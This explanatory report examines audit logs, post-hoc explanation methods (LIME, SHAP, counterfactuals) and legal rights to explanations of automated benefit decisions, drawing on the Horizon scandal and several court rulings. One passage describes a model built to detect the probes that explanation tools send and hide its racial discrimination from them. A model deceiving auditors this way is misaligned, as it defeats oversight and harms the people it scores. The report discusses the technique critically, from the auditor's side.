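Hashing a log entry doesn't prove that the entry was true when the office wrote it. If the caseworker ticked "payslips checked" without reading them, the false entry will still pass the hash check. Hashes also can't show that the log is complete, because an entry that nobody wrote has no hash. To find gaps, the office has to compare the log with an independent count. If the payment system shows 10,000 suspensions in a year and the log has 9,940 decisions, 60 payments were suspended without a recorded decision.

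### The Post Office and Horizon

The UK Post Office's Horizon system shows what can happen when an institution relies on computer records and also controls access to them. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, built by a company that became part of Fujitsu and introduced in Post Office branches from 1999. Sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran the branches, had to cover any shortfall they were responsible for. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded the money from them or prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

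Fujitsu kept a detailed archive of what happened at each branch. The Post Office could request extracts, but its contract covered only a limited number a year. Sub-postmasters saw the reports on their own terminals and had no direct access to the archive. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate whether the Horizon figures were reliable, and in many cases nothing indicated that it had even obtained the archived data.

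The law made this imbalance worse. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, repeatedly told the Post Office's helpline that the figures were wrong. He represented himself in the High Court, which in 2007 ordered him to repay about £26,000. He was also left with legal costs of around £321,000 and went bankrupt.

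In 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could add or change branch data remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. In the early version of Horizon, some of these additions could look as if the sub-postmaster had made them.

Better tamper protection would have solved only part of this problem. Fujitsu already used checksums, which are simpler than a hash chain, to show that nobody had altered files in the archive. But in 2015 a fault led Horizon to record one £8,000 transfer of cash to a Scottish branch four times, which left the accounts £24,000 out. An archive could preserve all four records, although three of the transfers never happened. A hash chain with its latest hash stored outside the company could have exposed changes to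 old entries, but a new transaction inserted by Fujitsu would have been added to the chain like any other. To detect such insertions, each entry had to identify who really wrote it, and someone other than the Post Office had to be able to inspect the entries.

Access therefore matters at least as much as cryptography for the benefits office. An ombudsman or court should be able to get the entries without relying on the office to choose which ones are relevant. According to VDE, the international draft allows third parties access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and later deletion. Those conditions are reasonable for another company, but applying them to a claimant who wants her own record would recreate much of the sub-postmasters' difficulty.

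### The costs of recording

Storage is cheap. At ten kilobytes per entry, a year of suspensions takes up about 100 megabytes. The more serious burden falls on the people the log describes.

The log creates a second copy of the claimant's income data and a lasting record that a model once flagged her as suspicious. Even after the correction, another department that saw the score of 63 might treat her as a risk. The office should limit access to people handling appeals, audits and faults, and should record who looks. It also has to be able to delete her details when the retention period ends, but removing an entry from the chain breaks every later hash. The usual solution is to keep the personal details in a separate file and put only their hash, made with a random number, into the chain. Once the office deletes the details and the number, the chain still works and the remaining hash is practically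 meaningless.

The same log records how quickly the caseworker works and which documents he opens. Managers could use those times to press the slowest staff to work faster, but those staff may be slower because they read the payslips. Staff who know they are being watched may also leave files open to look thorough, which would make the times a less reliable measure of how carefully they review cases. According to the European Commission, Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before subjecting the workers to a high-risk system at work. It is unclear whether a caseworker is "subject to" a model that scores claimants, but the office would be wise to inform him anyway. It could also agree with staff representatives that managers will see times for teams, and for individuals only when investigating a specific complaint.

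The log can also protect the caseworker. If the software company blames him for the wrongful suspension, the log can show that the screen never displayed the payment date and that he had forty files to finish that morning.

Requiring written reasons creates a problem that is harder to control, because a caseworker under pressure will soon find a standard sentence that the software will accept. A drop-down menu is even faster, but it lets him choose "undeclared income" without having looked for any. Demanding longer reasons would probably produce longer standard sentences. The office could instead ask him to name the document he relied on and the fact he found in it. A caseworker who has done the check can do this quickly, and inventing the details would be awkward. A supervisor could then check a few entries each week against the documents they cite.

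## How explanations are produced and tested

On 12 May, the caseworker's screen showed the sentence "Declared income is €330 below tax record". This was true, but the gap might have contributed little to the score of 63. The software had to identify which of the claimant's details contributed most to the score, and different methods can give different answers for the same claim.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

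People can read some models directly. Anyone with Kentucky's bail checklist could add up the points and see why a defendant counted as high risk. People can also follow a short list of rules or a small decision tree without a separate explanation.

Nobody can follow a neural network with millions of weights in the same way. Developers therefore apply a second method, which typically observes how the output changes when the input changes and summarises the pattern. The result is a post-hoc explanation. It has to be simpler than the model to be of any use, so it leaves something out. (Complexity is different from secrecy. A company can hide a simple formula, or publish a network that nobody understands.)

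Suppose a simplified version of the benefits model uses only two factors.

| Income gap | Recent change of address | Score | Recommendation at a threshold of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | Keep paying |
| Yes | No | 30 | Keep paying |
| No | Yes | 20 | Keep paying |
| Yes | Yes | 60 | Suspend |

These four rows are the whole model, so the office could print them. With 40 yes-or-no factors, the table would have more than a trillion rows, and the caseworker would need a summary.

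### LIME: a simple formula for one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, a method that approximates how a complex model behaves on cases similar to the one being explained. LIME creates many variations of the case, gets the model's score for each, and fits a linear formula to those scores, giving more weight to variations that resemble the original. The factors with the largest coefficients become the explanation.

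For a claimant who has both an income gap and a new address, the four rows cover every variation. If LIME weights them equally, the best-fitting formula starts at 5 and adds 30 for the gap and 20 for the address. It gives her 55, although the model gave her 60, because adding a fixed amount for each factor cannot reproduce the effect of factors that reinforce each other. If LIME instead halves a variation's weight for each factor that differs from her case, the amounts become about 33 and 23. Both pairs are correct for their weighting, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such uncertainty in LIME's results. With dozens of factors, LIME also has to sample variations at random, so two runs on the same claim can produce different explanations.

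LIME has been most convincing as a tool for developers. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a model that distinguished online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 92.4% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on a pattern specific to that collection, which would not help it classify other messages. In the original example, the words it relied on included "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. A developer who sees this can fix the model before anyone uses it.

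### SHAP: dividing the score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. In the benefits example, the two factors are the players and the payout is the rise in the score from 10 to 60. The rule adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each factor's contribution across those orders.

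| Order | Income gap adds | Address change adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income gap first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Address change first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 20 |

The income gap alone adds 20 points and the address change alone adds 10, but together they add 50. SHAP splits the extra 20 points equally, crediting the income gap with 30 points and the address change with 20. These credits add up to the full rise, whereas LIME's coefficients need not, as *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) points out.

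Lundberg and Lee prove that only one method of explaining a model's output by adding up credits for each factor has three desirable properties: the credits sum to the output, an absent factor gets no credit, and a factor's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the factor matters more. That method, SHAP, is therefore a principled way to divide credit among factors, but the proof does not show that a claimant needs such a division.

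Exact Shapley values also take too long to compute for most models with many factors. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that Lundberg and Lee's general approximations assume that the factors are independent and the model is linear. The benefits model isn't linear, as the extra 20 points show. Its factors are probably not independent either, since people often move when they change jobs, and a new job can make two income records disagree. SHAP also usually measures credits from the average score of a comparison group, so a different group would give the same claimant different credits.

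### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the facts that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for people who might want to understand an automated decision that affects them, contest it, or get a better result next time.

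The claimant with a score of 60 could receive either of two counterfactuals. Without the income gap she would have scored 20, and without the address change 30. Both scores are below 50, so removing either factor would have prevented the recommendation. SHAP's credits suggest that the income gap was the main reason and the address change a lesser one, but the counterfactuals show that the suspension depended on both.

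The credits can also mislead her about what would have happened. If the threshold were 35, she might subtract the 20 points for her address from 60, get 40, and conclude that the office would have suspended her anyway. But the model would have given her 30, and the office would have kept paying.

The counterfactual about the address is more revealing for a benefits office. Moving house is not a ground for stopping a benefit, yet this claimant would have kept hers if she hadn't moved. The caseworker would have missed this if the screen had shown only the factor with the highest credit. The claimant needs the counterfactual about income too, because she may be able to prove that the gap is only due to timing.

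A complex model allows many counterfactual explanations of the same decision, so the office could choose the one that embarrasses it least and still tell the truth.

### Explanations that misdescribe the model

LIME and SHAP can disagree even about which factor matters most. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Most had seen conflicting explanations of the same prediction in their own work, and they tended to choose between them by personal preference or rule of thumb. An office that chooses this way could end up with the method that makes its model look most reasonable.

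A supplier can also manipulate explanations. LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial variations of a person's data, many of which are unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of social security contributions. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that recognised such inputs. It discriminated by race when it scored real people but used harmless factors for the artificial ones, so the explanations often left race out. Other researchers have since made the trick harder by generating more realistic variations. An auditor can avoid it altogether by comparing the model's results for real claimants from different groups.

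Some explanations barely depend on the model. Many image systems produce a heatmap, which colours the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmap methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful heatmap should change completely. Some methods passed, but others produced almost the same heatmap as before, largely because they were highlighting the edges of objects.

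Later work has not removed these problems. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for sufficiently flexible models, methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a change in one factor would affect the output, which is often what claimants want to know. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, still lists instability as a limitation of post-hoc explanations. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, warns that a model can appear explainable while relying on something unrelated to the injury, citing hip fracture detection as an example.

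### Whether explanations help reviewers notice errors

A faithful explanation protects people only if the reviewer draws the right conclusion from it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), published in the medical journal JAMA, reports the largest trial of this in health care. In the trial, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states judged why patients had acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, first without AI and then with its predictions. A random half also saw heatmaps meant to explain the predictions.

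For half of the cases with AI, the researchers used deliberately biased models. One rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted areas of low bone density, which could in principle reveal the error, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The table shows how much the clinicians' accuracy changed from the 73.0% they achieved alone.

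| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of accuracy (the table's figures are rounded), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That interval includes a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left accuracy well below what the clinicians achieved without AI. Many of the clinicians may not have known what to look for, as nearly 67% were unaware that a model could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive.

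Such results may have causes other than flaws in the explanation method. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a 2023 mammography experiment, a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, so they showed what an expert considered suspicious. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports that these heatmaps still did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions among 92 radiologists.

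Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 33 that assessed trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six had a design that tested safety, for instance by including predictions known to be wrong. Two of these had positive results, two negative, one mixed and one null. Researchers have mostly asked whether clinicians like explanations, which may be a poor guide to how explanations affect decisions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a study of 86 intensive care doctors, found that ratings of usefulness did not correlate with whether an explanation had influenced the prescription.

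The review is more optimistic about explanations that give the clinician something to compare, such as similar past cases or the evidence for and against a diagnosis. Both positive safety results came from designs of this type, but the studies involved only 10 and 16 clinicians. The strongest study of counterfactual images measured understanding, trust and satisfaction among 118 non-experts. Outside medicine, *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts classified cases from tables and texts. Explanations that showed similar examples improved their results, but explanations that highlighted important features did not.

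A newer study gives less reason for optimism about examples. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone and 15.7 days when they saw a model's estimate, compared with 9.4 days for the model alone. Adding similar images from the model's training data as an explanation lowered the clinicians' error to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. Some clinicians did worse with these explanations, although confidence rose on average.

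Wider reviews also report mixed results. Of the 13 studies of performance covered in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, published in February 2026, five found that explanations helped, six found no effect and two found harm. In the visual reasoning tasks of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), most of the gain in accuracy came from the AI's prediction, and no format of additional support was significantly better than another. Written explanations seem to have the same limits. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found them helpful but relied on wrong advice just as often.

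The best evidence that explanations do help comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In separate experiments, Siemens factory workers inspected images of circuit boards and radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Adding heatmaps to the AI's score improved the workers' performance by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and the radiologists' by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3), compared with the score alone. The participants were experts doing realistic work, and the factory workers could compare the highlighted spot with the board in the image.

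But catching the AI's mistakes can account for only part of the factory workers' 7.7-point gain. The AI alone reached a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, the average of its success rates on defective and faultless boards. If the workers' gain is measured the same way, correcting every AI error could have added at most 4.4 points, so at least 3.3 points must have come from workers accepting correct advice that they would otherwise have rejected.

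*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that a team's accuracy can rise because people follow correct advice more often, or because they get better at telling correct advice from incorrect. Summarising earlier work, it says that explanations encourage people to follow advice without making them better at judging whether it is correct. However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review from June 2026, mentions a clinician study in which explanations improved a combined measure of accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

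For a claimant, the source of the gain matters a great deal. In the earlier example, the office's caseworkers caught 30% of wrong recommendations and overrode 2% of correct ones. If a new explanation made them more inclined to agree, those rates might fall to 20% and 1%. Total errors would then drop from 472 to 416, and the office could report that explanations had improved its decisions, but caseworkers would prevent only 80 wrongful suspensions instead of 120. To measure the effect of its explanations, an office should therefore remove them for a random half of its caseworkers and compare both rates between the two groups.

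### What the standards allow someone to check

An office that promises explainable AI is most likely to refer to four documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. IEEE 7001, from the engineers' association IEEE, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 international technical specification, describes methods of explanation and when they are suitable. *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020) is guidance for organisations from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

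| Document | What it sets out | What an outsider could check at the benefits office | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | A system should give reasons, make them understandable, make them accurate, and stay within the limits of its knowledge | Whether changing the stated factor changes the score as the explanation implies | How accurate is accurate enough |
| IEEE 7001 | Levels from 0 to 5 for each audience, including users and accident investigators | Whether the software has the function that a level requires | Whether the function helps anyone find an error |
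| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Approaches to explanation for different audiences and stages of a system's life | Whether the office can justify its choice of method | Which method it should have chosen |
| ICO and Turing | Six kinds of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact | Whether the office's records and letters cover each relevant kind | Whether the recipient can use them |

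IEEE 7001 is the easiest to test against. At level 3 for users, the system must briefly explain its most recent action on request, and at level 4 it must also explain what it would do in a given situation. A caseworker could check the level 4 requirement in a minute by asking what the score would be without the address change. But a system could meet both requirements while caseworkers continued to confirm wrong suspensions.

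NIST's distinction between understandable and accurate reasons is the most useful idea in the four documents, because a SHAP chart can be easy to read but wrong about what would change the score. NIST's last principle also clearly applies to late wages. The EDPS similarly recommends that systems show how confident they are. It says a welfare system should alert a person when income records conflict with declared income, and hand over the case where necessary. The benefits model instead treated the conflict as a reason for suspicion. None of the four documents sets a minimum catch rate, so an office can follow them all without learning whether its explanations work.

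### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that public bodies should avoid the problem by using models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she reasons that if a post-hoc explanation matched the model in every case, the office could use the explanation as its model. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong for some people, and the reviewer can't tell which. If it matched in 90% of cases, 1,000 of the office's 10,000 yearly recommendations would come with an explanation that misdescribes what the model did.

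Rudin's second argument is that when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and income, readable models are often as accurate, or nearly as accurate, as less readable ones. Her example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, that predicted re-arrest in Florida data about as well as COMPAS did. Lundberg and Lee assume instead that the most accurate models for large datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Both positions can be right, since no one has found a similarly short list of rules for interpreting mammograms. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, a heart study from 2026, cites Rudin and reports no loss of performance, but it relies on SHAP, so it supports her argument less than it seems to.

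A stronger objection is that reviewers may not catch more errors with a readable model. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) by having people estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Participants who could see a short formula were better at predicting the model's estimates but worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual flats, apparently because the extra information distracted them. Clinicians may also miss errors. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Ud Din and colleagues compared post-hoc explanations with a directly readable model in a study of ten doctors. The doctors complied with 86% of predictions, even in cases that the researchers had chosen because the model was wrong.

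Some medical researchers conclude that explanations are the wrong safeguard. Nicolson and colleagues quote the view that thorough validation, inside and outside the hospital that built a model, is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explainability. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands because trials have shown that they work. The analogy is weaker for a benefits office, which has to give each claimant a reason that the law recognises even if a trial has shown that its model is right 96% of the time.

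The case for readable models is therefore stronger for courts, auditors and welfare lawyers than for a caseworker with forty files. A lawyer who could read the four-row table would see that moving house can end someone's benefit, without having to trust an explanation or wait for a claimant to appeal.

Rudin also offers a weaker rule, under which organisations that still want a complex model would report how accurate the best readable alternative would be. Suppose the office's fitted model makes 400 wrong recommendations a year and a points table would make 450. The office would then have to argue in public that 50 fewer errors are worth using a model that nobody can read. If the points table also made 400, the office could not justify the fitted model by its accuracy.

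## What people are told and how they can challenge a decision

A claimant usually has only the office's letter to work from, whereas a welfare lawyer can challenge a readable model without meeting any claimants. The law entitles the claimant to information at several points. When the office collects her data, the GDPR requires it to tell her about any solely automated decisions and give her meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. She can ask for this again later, along with a copy of her data. When the office stops her payment, administrative law normally requires it to give reasons. The AI Act also entitles her to an explanation if she requests one. For solely automated decisions, UK law requires the office to give her information about the particular decision even if she doesn't ask.

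### The refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 of the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading ruling on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency gave her a score indicating very good credit and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

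A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought the woman needed at least the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice instead held that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because most people could not use it to contest the decision. The agency must make clear to her which of her data it used, and it cannot refuse because the calculation is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed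 the result, which is the kind of counterfactual explanation described earlier.

The word "actually" may prove important because if the benefits office sends a claimant a LIME or SHAP explanation that misdescribes its model, it has arguably not explained the procedure it applied. The Court did not discuss such methods, but it required the agency to explain why the score it gave the customer differed from the one that lost her the contract.

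Companies often answer such requests by claiming a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal one, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. The agency must give the allegedly secret information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list. A benefits office therefore couldn't refuse a request just by citing its supplier's claim of secrecy.

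The customer has to rely on the authority or court to examine any information she is not allowed to see, and this can be slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency owed her more information, but the city office responsible for enforcement decided that the agency had supplied enough. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian court's finding, and the case then went back to Vienna.

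The right to an explanation of a model's logic is clear only for solely automated decisions under Article 22, so a public office whose caseworkers are meaningfully involved can argue that it does not have to give one.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

Article 86 of the AI Act would fill much of this gap. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The benefits office would owe her this explanation even if a caseworker had signed the decision. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

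On a plain reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date. The European Union's amending regulation postponed the other high-risk duties, but the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date is unchanged.

An office that wanted to refuse an explanation could still argue that no benefits model is high-risk yet, because Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, does not apply to these models until December 2027. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

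The office's better argument is the transitional rule in Article 111(2). The consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* limits how far "this Regulation", and not only Chapter III, applies to high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date. Read literally, the rule would let a benefits office with an unchanged model refuse explanations under Article 86 until August 2030. But the recital explaining the grace period is about further copies of a product, design changes and certification, which suggests that the legislators had suppliers in mind, not claimants asking for reasons. It is unclear which reading a court would accept, so until one decides, a claimant would be wise to rely on the GDPR and administrative law as well.

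### What national courts make public bodies disclose

French law is stricter than the GDPR about decisions made solely by algorithm. On 12 June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, upheld a law allowing public authorities to make more such decisions, largely because of its safeguards. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm, and explain the algorithm's main characteristics on request. If it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not base a decision solely on that algorithm. When someone objects, the authority must reconsider without relying on the algorithm alone.

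The Council added that officials must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in a form she can understand, how it treated her case. They therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without their control and approval. The benefits model does not revise itself if managers approve each new version. But the office would still fail to meet the requirement to explain if nobody there could say why a recent change of address adds eleven points.

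The French administrative code requires disclosure even when an algorithm only contributes to a decision, so a caseworker's signature would not remove the duty. According to Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, the authority must disclose how far and in what way the algorithm contributed, the data and their sources, the parameters, and the operations the algorithm performed.

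Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on software that had posted schoolteachers to distant provinces, sometimes while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted. In April 2019 (judgment 2270) it accepted that the ministry could use such software but treated the algorithm as an administrative rule, which citizens must be able to know and judges must be able to review. The ministry had to disclose who had designed the algorithm, how they had developed it, how it reached decisions, and what priorities and data it used. In December 2019 (judgment 8472) the court added that a person must be able to check and overturn the automated decision, and that the algorithm must not discriminate. It gave little weight to suppliers' secrecy, reasoning that a company that provides tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.

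The Spanish Supreme Court has ordered disclosure of the source code of BOSCO, software that electricity suppliers use to check whether a household qualifies for a discount on its bill. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the code in September 2018, amid concern that BOSCO was rejecting people who qualified. Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical specification and test results but not to the code. Civio argued in *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) that the government was using intellectual property as an excuse for withholding the code.

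Two lower courts had sided with the government. They accepted that the state can own the copyright in its software, and that publishing the code could help an attacker reach linked databases containing tax records, disability records and the names of domestic violence victims. The government's lawyer argued that BOSCO was only a tool, since anyone refused the discount could still challenge the refusal in court. They could, but a court hearing one household's case would not necessarily find an error that affected thousands of others.

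In *Sentencia 1119/2025* of 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that Civio was entitled to the source code so that it could check whether BOSCO followed the law. The court described access to public information as a constitutional right that becomes especially important when automated systems decide on social rights. It held only that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, so the judgment does not entitle the public to the code of every government program.

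BOSCO's code contains the rules, so a programmer can compare it with the statute. The benefits model's code would reveal much less on its own, because it shows how the software combines factors but not necessarily how much weight each one gets. An outsider would also need the fitted weights and the threshold, and probably some test cases.

Civio needed almost seven years to obtain the ruling. In the Netherlands, public bodies may have to disclose such information without waiting for a request. Kastanas and Pavlidis report that in the *Aerius* cases the Dutch Council of State required authorities to publish the fundamental choices behind an automated decision system promptly and on their own initiative. They also report that in 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the use of SyRI, a system for detecting social security fraud, because it lacked transparency and adequate safeguards.

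### The British safeguards

Article 22C of the UK GDPR applies when a significant decision is solely automated. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the draft guidance of 31 March, explains what each of the four safeguards requires:

- Information about the decision must cover what the organisation decided, how and why, and the effect on the person. It should include the factors that contributed, any profiling, and any influence from another organisation's data. Repeating a general privacy notice is not enough.
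- Representations are the person's chance to give her side and supply information the organisation missed.
- Human intervention means that someone with the authority and training to change the decision reviews it, considering both the original data and her new evidence.
- Contesting the decision means having a process for challenging or appealing it. The organisation must explain this process when it gives her the decision.

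A claimant would probably use the last three in a single letter. The office must respond without undue delay and within one month of receiving it. If the case is complex or she has made several requests, the office can take another two months, but it has to tell her why within the first month.

Suppose the claimant with the late wages lived in Britain, and the office received her objection on 1 June and restored her payment on 30 June. The office would have met the time limit, but she would have gone seven weeks without the payment. With the full extension, she might have had to wait until 1 September, 16 weeks after the suspension. The draft does not require an organisation to put a decision on hold during the review, so the claimant could fall behind with her rent even if the office met every deadline.

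### Review after the decision

When a caseworker examines every recommendation before a payment stops, the ICO calls this "human involvement". It calls a review under Article 22C, which covers only the cases of people who object, "human intervention". The ICO warns organisations not to confuse the two, because a review on request does not turn a solely automated decision into a human one. A manager's spot checks don't count as intervention, because the affected person must be able to start the review.

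The difference is large even if the later review is excellent. In the earlier example, caseworkers caught 30% of the wrong recommendations, preventing 120 wrongful suspensions and leaving 280. If one in ten of those 280 claimants objects and the reviewer corrects nine out of ten of their cases, he restores about 25 payments. He catches errors at three times the caseworkers' rate but corrects only about a fifth as many.

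The later reviewer has one advantage, because the claimant can explain that her employer paid her late and show him where to look. An office can get some of that advantage earlier by telling claimants about a discrepancy and giving them ten days to explain it before it stops any payments. If the suspension was right, the office would pay ten extra days of benefit. But it must not penalize people for failing to answer, as happened in Michigan, where the system treated silence as evidence of fraud.

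### Two letters to the claimant

The table shows two versions of the letter the office might send on 12 May. Each of the first two columns is a complete letter when read from top to bottom, and the third column shows how the two letters differ.

| A letter that only appears to meet the duties | A letter that meets them | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| We have reviewed your claim and suspended your benefit. | We stopped your benefit today because our records suggest that you earned €330 more in April than you declared. | The second gives a reason that she can dispute. |
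| We considered your income, your circumstances and other relevant information. | You declared €1,150. The tax authority's record shows €1,480. The law counts wages in the month in which you earned them. | She can compare the figures with her payslips, and the rule shows her why the date of her wages matters. |
| Our staff take every decision with the support of a modern computer system. | A computer model compared your claim with past claims and recommended that we stop payment. A caseworker confirmed this without opening your payslips. | The second gives the model's real role, as Article 86 requires, and reveals how little the caseworker checked. |
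| Your score was 63. You can find the formula on our website. | The model would not have recommended this if the two income figures had matched. Your recent change of address also raised your score, but it is not a legal reason to stop a benefit. | The first offers a number and a formula. The second explains what would have changed the result. |
| If you have any questions, please contact us. | You can tell us why the figures differ, send us evidence and ask a different caseworker to review our decision. Please write or telephone by 23 June. We will answer within one month, or tell you within that month why we need longer. You can also appeal to the court if you disagree with our answer. | The first offers a conversation. The second describes the remedies and time limits. |

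Almost every sentence in the first letter could be accurate, and a manager with a checklist might approve it because it mentions the data, the system, the score and a contact. Kastanas and Pavlidis warn that officials may give little more than a reference to the system's output as their reasons, and this letter does much the same.

The second letter communicates the same wrong decision but gives the claimant what she needs to correct it. No office would want to admit that its caseworker had not opened the payslips. A manager who read that admission before the letter went out would probably tell him to open them, and the office might then have no reason to send the letter. Drafting an honest explanation can therefore improve the decision itself.

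An office has little reason to fear that disclosing its use of income data will help people cheat, because a claimant who knows that the office compares her declaration with tax records still can't change those records. The concern is stronger for an address, since some people might delay reporting a move. In a dispute over access under the GDPR, the office could submit the address factor to the data-protection authority or a court and argue for secrecy, but it could hardly justify withholding the income figures.

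### What appeals reveal

If reviewers keep reversing decisions that people challenge, the ICO considers this a possible sign that the automated system has a problem. Reviewers reverse other decisions because the claimant supplies evidence that the office could not have had. But if the evidence, such as payslips, was already on file or the office could have asked for it, the office's procedure is at fault even if the model worked as designed. The office should therefore record why it reversed each decision.

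A low number of appeals is weak evidence that a system is sound. For example, two offices might each suspend 10,000 payments. The first makes 100 mistakes, and half of the claimants affected appeal successfully. The second makes 2,000 mistakes, but its letters are so vague that only 1% of the claimants affected appeal, all successfully. The first office therefore reverses 50 decisions and the second only 20, so the second would look better to a minister who counted only reversals, even though it made 20 times as many mistakes.

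Britain's Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for people with disabilities or long-term illnesses, shows the scale of the problem in decisions made by people. Ministers told Parliament in 2019 that officials had made about four million decisions since the benefit began. Claimants had appealed roughly 10% of them, and tribunals had overturned about 5% of the total, or half of those appealed. We can infer little from these figures about the 90% that nobody appealed. The process may have deterred some claimants, who had to ask the department to reconsider before starting a separate appeal, which is hard for someone who is seriously ill. Others may have thought the decision was right. The same uncertainty affects the Medicare reversals discussed earlier.

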